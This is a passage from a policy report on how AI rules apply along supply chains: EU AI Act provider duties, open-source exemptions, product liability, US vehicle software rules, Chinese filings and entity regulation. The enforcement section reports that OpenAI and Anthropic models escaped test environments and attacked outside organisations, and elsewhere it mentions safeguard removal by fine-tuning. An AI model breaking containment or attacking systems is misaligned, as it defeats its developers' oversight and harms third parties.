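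All this information travels down the supply chain. The Act does not require the Lisbon firm to tell the developer who its customers are, so the developer learns nothing new about the law office.

The Act sets stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or help judges apply the law. The maker of such a system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that this covers suppliers of any component, including models. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model. Read literally, the rule requires a developer that publishes such a model's weights to sign an agreement with every maker of a high-risk system that downloads them, although the developer has no list of those makers.

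According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), recent amendments postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts or medical devices.

### When an integrator becomes the provider

An integrator can take on heavier duties by changing a product's purpose. The European Commission's *Article 25*, an annotated text of that part of the Act, lists three ways for a company to become the provider of a high-risk system: putting its own name on one, substantially modifying one, or giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. If a recruitment agency bought the contract reader and set it to rank job applicants, the agency would become the provider. The Lisbon firm would no longer be the provider but would still have to cooperate with the agency.

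The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat the original developer as the model's provider, even if it has no office in Europe. Uploading weights to a public website counts as placing the model on the EU market, and the developer, not the website, is responsible. If a developer clearly forbids use of its model in the EU but a Brazilian company sells a product containing the model in Portugal, the Brazilian company becomes the model's provider.

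A company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change is significant. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original's training computing, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for the most powerful class of models and 3.3 × 10²² for the rest.

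Training compute is usually proportional to a model's parameters multiplied by its training examples. Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters alone, so the test comes close to asking whether the modifier used a third as much data as the original developer. Suppose the Lisbon firm fine-tunes a model on 5,000 leases of 10,000 tokens each and goes through them three times:

5,000 × 10,000 × 3 = 150 million tokens

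If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, the firm's share is 0.001%. The firm would need about 33,000 times as much text to reach a third.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet its threshold of a third of the original model's training compute. It wanted to spare small companies, and a stricter rule would have covered many of the makers of the more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen. However, compute is a poor measure of how much a modification matters for safety. Lermen and colleagues removed Llama 2's safeguards for $200, which must have taken far less than a third of the original compute, and merging two models takes almost no training. The legal standard is a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and compute is only an indicator, so the Commission could still pursue someone who strips out safeguards with little compute.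 No court has yet ruled on how far it could go.

### The open-source exemptions

Developers of open models do not have to write technical documentation for regulators, give documentation to integrators or, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, which usually means those above the 10²⁵ threshold.

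The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and the developer may not charge for it. A licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or requires large companies to ask for a separate licence, as Llama 2's did for companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

The guidelines also let a developer verify who is downloading, provided the checks do not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. An American company that published weights but voluntarily refused downloads from certain countries, as an export control would require, could therefore lose the European exemption if the Commission thought the refusal unfair.

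The exemption affects integrators most when they have the least information. If the Lisbon firm builds on a small open model, nobody owes it any documentation beyond what the developer chose to publish. If it uses one of the largest open models, such as Kimi K3, the developer probably falls in the systemic-risk class and owes it full documentation, though the firm might have trouble getting this if the Beijing company does not reply.

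### The Commission's first four months of enforcement

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the model rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, and order corrective measures, according to the law firm WSGR's briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

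The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the requests to 1 September and says they went to more than thirty companies. The AI Office also opened a channel for integrators to report model developers that have not given them what the Act requires. This gives regulators a source of information inside the supply chain, which export-control agencies have rarely had.

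Two incidents became the first real test of these powers. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission questioned both companies in October. It later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

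Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or development that are not yet on the market. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a product it sells. That might cover a model that writes the company's code, but the argument is harder to make for one that has only been tested.

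Enforcement also depends on having enough staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Uuk describes an open letter in which Pour Demain and others point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and urge the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Makers of ordinary encryption also classify their own products, but their mistakes matter much less.

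A recall would work well on a hosted model. For published weights, the Commission could order the developer and European download sites to remove the file, but it could not recall existing copies.

### Security duties for the whole product

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts responsibility on whoever makes the finished product. It covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, so it applies to the offline contract reader but mostly not to purely online services. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The other main duties start on 11 December 2027.

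A manufacturer must exercise due diligence over every third-party component, including open-source code that nobody sells. It might check whether the component still gets security updates, look it up in a database of known flaws, or run its own tests. It must keep a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of at least the product's top-level components. If it finds a flaw in a component, it must tell whoever maintains that component and fix the flaw in its own product. It must normally provide fixes for at least five years.

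Model weights raise the same difficulty here as under the EAR. The Act defines software as the part of a system that consists of computer code, and weights are not code. A regulator would probably assess the model together with the program that runs it, since the product needs both to work. Checking the weights for flaws is harder than settling the definition. Databases of known flaws mostly describe mistakes in code, but a model can behave badly because of something in its training data, which open releases rarely document in full.

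The Act covers weaknesses in a product but not what the product can do, so a program that writes working exploits would comply if it were itself secure.

### Liability for a defective component

The new Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI. The claimant must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but courts may presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence or if the defect is too technically difficult for the claimant to prove.

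The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the product, and the claimant can recover the whole sum from either. A component can be intangible, including a digital service that the product needs to work, so a hosted model could qualify. The component's maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product.

Suppose a company in Porto sells a phone app that suggests insulin doses, and the language model inside it confuses two units of measurement. A patient who takes the wrong dose can sue both the company and the model's developer. The developer would argue that it sold a general-purpose model and the company chose to use it for dosing, and it would often win. Its case would be much weaker if it had advertised the model for medical use.

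The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but not a company that builds it into a commercial product. If the Porto company had used open weights posted by a volunteer, it would bear the whole loss. This gives it a financial reason to prefer a supplier that can share the cost of a claim, or at least one that tests its models.

The directive provides compensation only for death, injury, and damage to private property and data. A law office that loses money because the contract reader missed a clause has no claim under it and must rely on its contract with the Lisbon firm. The directive also does not help a company if an attacker uses a model to break into its network, because the model did what the attacker wanted.

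### Chinese and Russian software in American cars

In January 2025 BIS adopted a rule on vehicle components that keeps some foreign software out of the US market. It bars carmakers from knowingly importing or selling connected vehicles (passenger cars that communicate with outside networks) if their communication or automated-driving systems run certain software from companies that China or Russia owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. The software ban starts with model year 2027, and a ban on communications hardware starts with model year 2030.

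Carmakers and importers must file declarations of conformity with BIS, certifying that they have checked their supply chains and are not making prohibited transactions, and must keep the supporting records for ten years. BIS first proposed requiring a full bill of materials, then decided to let them choose their own evidence. The rule does not cover software that a Chinese or Russian company finished before 17 March 2026 and has not altered since.

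The rule also excludes open-source software if anyone can read, change and share all its source code. A company loses this exclusion if it alters the code for its own product and keeps the changes private. Model weights fit the exclusion badly because nobody can read them as source code. If a carmaker fine-tuned an open Chinese model for its automated-driving system and kept the result private, the exclusion would probably not apply. The same model running a voice assistant on a separate entertainment computer might fall outside the rule.

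Few carmakers sell in the United States, and each has a lot to lose there, which makes them good control points. But they know only as much about their supply chains as their suppliers disclose. Thales Alenia had the same problem with its satellites, and cars have many more suppliers. A supplier's programmer can also copy a module without telling anyone.

### How China registers applications

Since August 2023, China has required providers of public generative AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration. Applications that only call a model already on file have a simpler process and register with a local office. By the end of 2024, the national administration had accepted filings for 302 services, and local offices had registered 105 applications during that year.

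A registered application has to show users the name and filing number of the model it uses. This lets regulators check the model thoroughly once and then trace it into each product. If the application's maker has fine-tuned the model, the application generally needs its own filing. Under technical guidance from February 2024, companies that build on someone else's model are to choose one already on file, which in practice keeps foreign models out of services offered to the public in China.

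The assessment mainly covers content. Under the same guidance, developers must test a sample of answers, and at least 90% must be acceptable by standards that include political ones. A model could pass and still write effective malware. The tracing method could work with a different test, and no Western regulator has an equivalent. The system covers services offered to the public in China, so tools used only within a company and products sold only abroad do not need to appear in it.

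### Regulating the company that develops the model

Duties can also apply to the developer as a company, whatever it is building. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose this for the largest developers in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Their sample text would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. They leave open what such a company would have to do, with options ranging from publishing information about its safety practices to licensing like that of a nuclear plant.

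Much of Ball and Ramakrishnan's case is about the problems with using a model's characteristics to trigger regulatory duties. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics. Its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed that month. Training compute is also becoming harder to measure. They ask whether the total should include the computing used to generate synthetic training data, which determines how distilled models count. They also warn against using dangerous behaviour as the trigger, because developers would then have a reason not to look for it.

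A company's spending is easier to measure and changes more slowly. If a developer splits into subsidiaries to stay under the spending threshold, courts and regulators already have ways to treat them as one firm. A rule that applies to the company can also cover things other than models, such as an algorithm that a rival government would like to steal. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can quickly make a safe product risky.

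Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed entity rule would have trouble with developers that spend little or are abroad. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. The company's real spending was much higher, but the figure suggests how little it could cost to follow the leaders. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous capabilities spread well behind the frontier, an entity rule would be necessary but perhaps inadequate, and say they have no very good answer to the rest of the problem. Open models are only months behind the frontier on cyber skills, so part of that situation already exists.

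California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts heavier duties on those with revenue above $500 million. In Congress, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, Mills reports. The executive branch is also considering a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would be legally binding on every frontier developer, according to Lawfare. The advocacy group ARI objects that no law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks.

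Ball (2025) had earlier suggested a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers certified by a private body would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse. This would encourage good practice inside the developer, but it would also remove one of the developer's reasons to care what its integrators' customers are doing. Ball also notes that developers of open models cannot guarantee safeguards that a user can remove.

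### Regulating uses and deployers

Unlike entity rules, rules on use apply whichever model a product contains. A hospital that uses AI to triage patients has the same duties whether the model came from OpenAI or from an anonymous upload. The deployer also knows what the system is used for, which the model developer rarely does.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think this approach is more burdensome than it appears. A 2025 Texas bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI materially affected access to jobs, credit and other services. They argue that because the bill counted small steps towards a decision, an employer might have had to write an assessment before advertising a job on social media. A deployer also cannot see or correct behaviour the model learned in training, such as deceiving its user.

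The EU has gone furthest in imposing such duties, but progress has been slow. Its postponed high-risk rules depend heavily on national regulators, and by March 2026 only eight member states had reported setting up the required contact point, according to a parliamentary briefing cited by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The main weakness of use rules against the dangers that export controls address is that they work on people who are willing to comply. A ransomware gang that uses AI is also a deployer, but the law already forbids what it does, and a new duty to assess the impact of its AI would add nothing. Use rules are more helpful against careless companies, which cause many of the ordinary harms from AI but few of the ones that worry defence ministries.

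### Strengthening the targets

If a capability is going to spread anyway, a government can try to make it less useful to attackers. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure if dangerous models spread. They point out that restricting who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between rival governments.

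In cybersecurity much of this comes down to speed. When a software company publishes a fix, it also shows attackers where the flaw was, which is how GLM-5.3 produced its Firefox exploits. Suppose that ten million people use a program and half of those still unprotected install the update each day. After n days the number at risk is

10,000,000 × 0.5ⁿ

If an attack takes ten days to write, fewer than 10,000 people are still exposed when it arrives, compared with 2.5 million if it takes two days. Automatic updates protect users regardless of which model the attacker used or who supplied it. The Cyber Resilience Act, whose drafters were mostly thinking about insecure devices, will require automatic updates by default where they suit the product, so it may do more against AI-assisted hacking than the AI Act.

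In biology, the equivalent control point is the screening of DNA orders. The companies that make DNA to order are identifiable, and they can check requested sequences against those of dangerous organisms. A model's instructions are less useful to someone who cannot get the material.

Resilience is expensive, and potential victims pay for it. A bank can afford to replace old systems, while a rural hospital may run equipment that its manufacturer stopped updating years ago. Some targets cannot be hardened quickly, however much is spent. Defenders also need strong models to find their own flaws before attackers do, so resilience depends on the access that the June order cut off. Its supporters are right that it is the only one of these policies that still works after weights have spread, but it takes time, and controls on closed models are one way to gain time.

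### Products built on anonymous weights

People often repost, merge and rename open weights until nobody can say who trained them. The Lisbon firm could build its offline contract reader, or one of the other products above, on such weights.

| Rule | If the developer is known | If nobody knows who made the weights |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act duties on models | The developer, with exemptions for smaller open models | Probably nobody, unless the integrator retrains the model heavily |
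| AI Act duties on high-risk systems | The product maker, with the developer's help | The product maker alone |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The product maker | The product maker, which would struggle to show due diligence |
| Product Liability Directive | The product maker, plus a commercial developer whose model was defective | The product maker alone |
| US connected-vehicle rule | The carmaker | The carmaker, which could not easily show that the software is not Chinese or Russian |
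| Chinese registration | The application's maker, relying on the model's filing | The application's maker, which would need its own filing |
| Entity regulation | The developer, if it is large enough and within reach | Nobody |

The product maker has duties in nearly every row of the table, and it cannot pass them to a developer it can't find. A company with a reputation and insurance therefore has good reasons to choose weights with a known history. This could push anonymous weights out of established firms' products even without a ban on publishing them.

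None of these duties applies to a person who downloads the file and runs it privately, because that person sells nothing and has no product to withdraw.
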